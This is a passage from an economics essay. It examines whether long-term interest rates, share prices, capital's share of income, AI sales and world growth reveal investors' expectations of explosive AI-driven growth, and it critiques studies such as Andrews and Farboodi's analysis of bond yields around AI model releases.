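| 50% | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 100% | 8.7 points | Nobody would lend |

A low probability of explosive growth raises interest rates only slightly because lenders care most about the futures in which they will need the money. They would hardly need it in an explosion, so the bond's price depends mainly on the ordinary future, which is still likely. A 10% chance of an explosion adds only 0.3 points, which an investor could easily mistake for the effect of government debt or a change in monetary policy. Low rates are good evidence that investors didn't consider explosive growth nearly certain within 30 years, but they don't rule out Davidson's 30% probability, especially as his forecast runs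 to 2100.

The two columns are also nearly identical. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) proves a more general version of this result for "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (growth so fast that nothing is scarce). Either one makes money irrelevant, so asset prices can't show which one investors expect.

Uncertainty can instead lower interest rates. Suppose people are sure that their income will double in 30 years, then learn that AI will either quadruple it or leave it unchanged, with equal probability. Their expected income rises from 2 to 2.5 times today's level, but they now have a reason to save in case it doesn't grow. With γ at 1, a bond that pays out in 30 years becomes 25% more valuable, and the interest rate falls by about 0.8 points. A worker who fears losing a job to AI might save more for this reason even while expecting the economy to boom.

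Andrews and Farboodi tested how markets reacted to 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, the average release made investors lower their estimate of the annual probability of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points or, if γ is 1, lower their expected growth rate by a similar amount. They found that changes in uncertainty didn't explain the fall in yields.

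This is hard to believe if taken literally, because fifteen such cuts add up to about 2 percentage points. Unless their views rebounded between releases, investors would have had to start with at least a 2% annual chance of doom or bliss (45% over 30 years), or else give up nearly all the growth they had expected. The measurement periods also overlap. Three releases fell between 3 November and 6 December 2023, so other news that moved bonds in those weeks could be counted several times. The study provides no evidence that new AI models made investors expect explosive growth, and only weak evidence that the models made them more pessimistic.

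Other objections concern the theory. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought longer lives or other new things worth paying for, people might save more to afford them. People who fear extinction might also keep saving in case they survive.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a reason to expect an even larger rise in rates. In his model, AI shifts income from workers to the people who control AI systems, and households that are wealthier when AI arrives control more of them. The resulting competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. If he is right, the absence of high rates is stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon.

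Interest rates rose in the autumn of 2026, but for ordinary reasons. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve made its first increase in three years in September, with inflation at 3.6% and war in Iran raising energy prices. The Fed sets a short-term rate to control inflation, while the test requires a rise in real rates over 20 or 30 years that inflation, government borrowing and central bank policy can't explain.

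Share prices are even harder to interpret, although Kokotajlo preferred the market value of AI companies to world output as a warning sign. Chow and colleagues point out that fast growth would increase future profits but also raise interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would lower share prices too. A high valuation may also just mean that investors expect one company to take business from others.

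### Which observations should change the forecast

The warning times below are rough. Those for AI sales and world growth assume that AI sales double every year, as in the earlier table, and would be longer if sales grew more slowly.

| What to watch | Raises the probability of explosive growth | Lowers it | Warning before 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates over 30 years | A rise of several points without another explanation | Rates stay low as AI improves | Up to 30 years, if investors are right |
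| Capital's share of income | It rises by several points a year | It stays flat while AI spreads | About 7 doublings of effective capital once it reaches 60% |
| AI sales | They pass 1% of world output and still double every year | Growth slows sharply below 1% | Five to six years |
| Productivity outside the technology industry | It accelerates for several years, including in factories and construction | It stays near 2% despite wide use of AI | Probably a few years |
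| World growth | It passes 9% | It stays near 3% after AI can do most jobs | Two to three years |

Measures of how much AI research is automated could give earlier warning than any of these indicators except interest rates, but they can't show whether the gains will spread beyond software.

Most of the evidence so far against an approaching growth explosion concerns its timing. Davidson would have expected 3% growth in 2026, and also in 2035 if AI still couldn't replace most workers. His claim about how such AI would affect growth can be properly tested only after companies can buy it. If AI could do nearly all remote work at low cost and world growth were still about 3% ten years later, the most likely explanation would be bottlenecks or weak demand, and his 60% estimate would look much too high.
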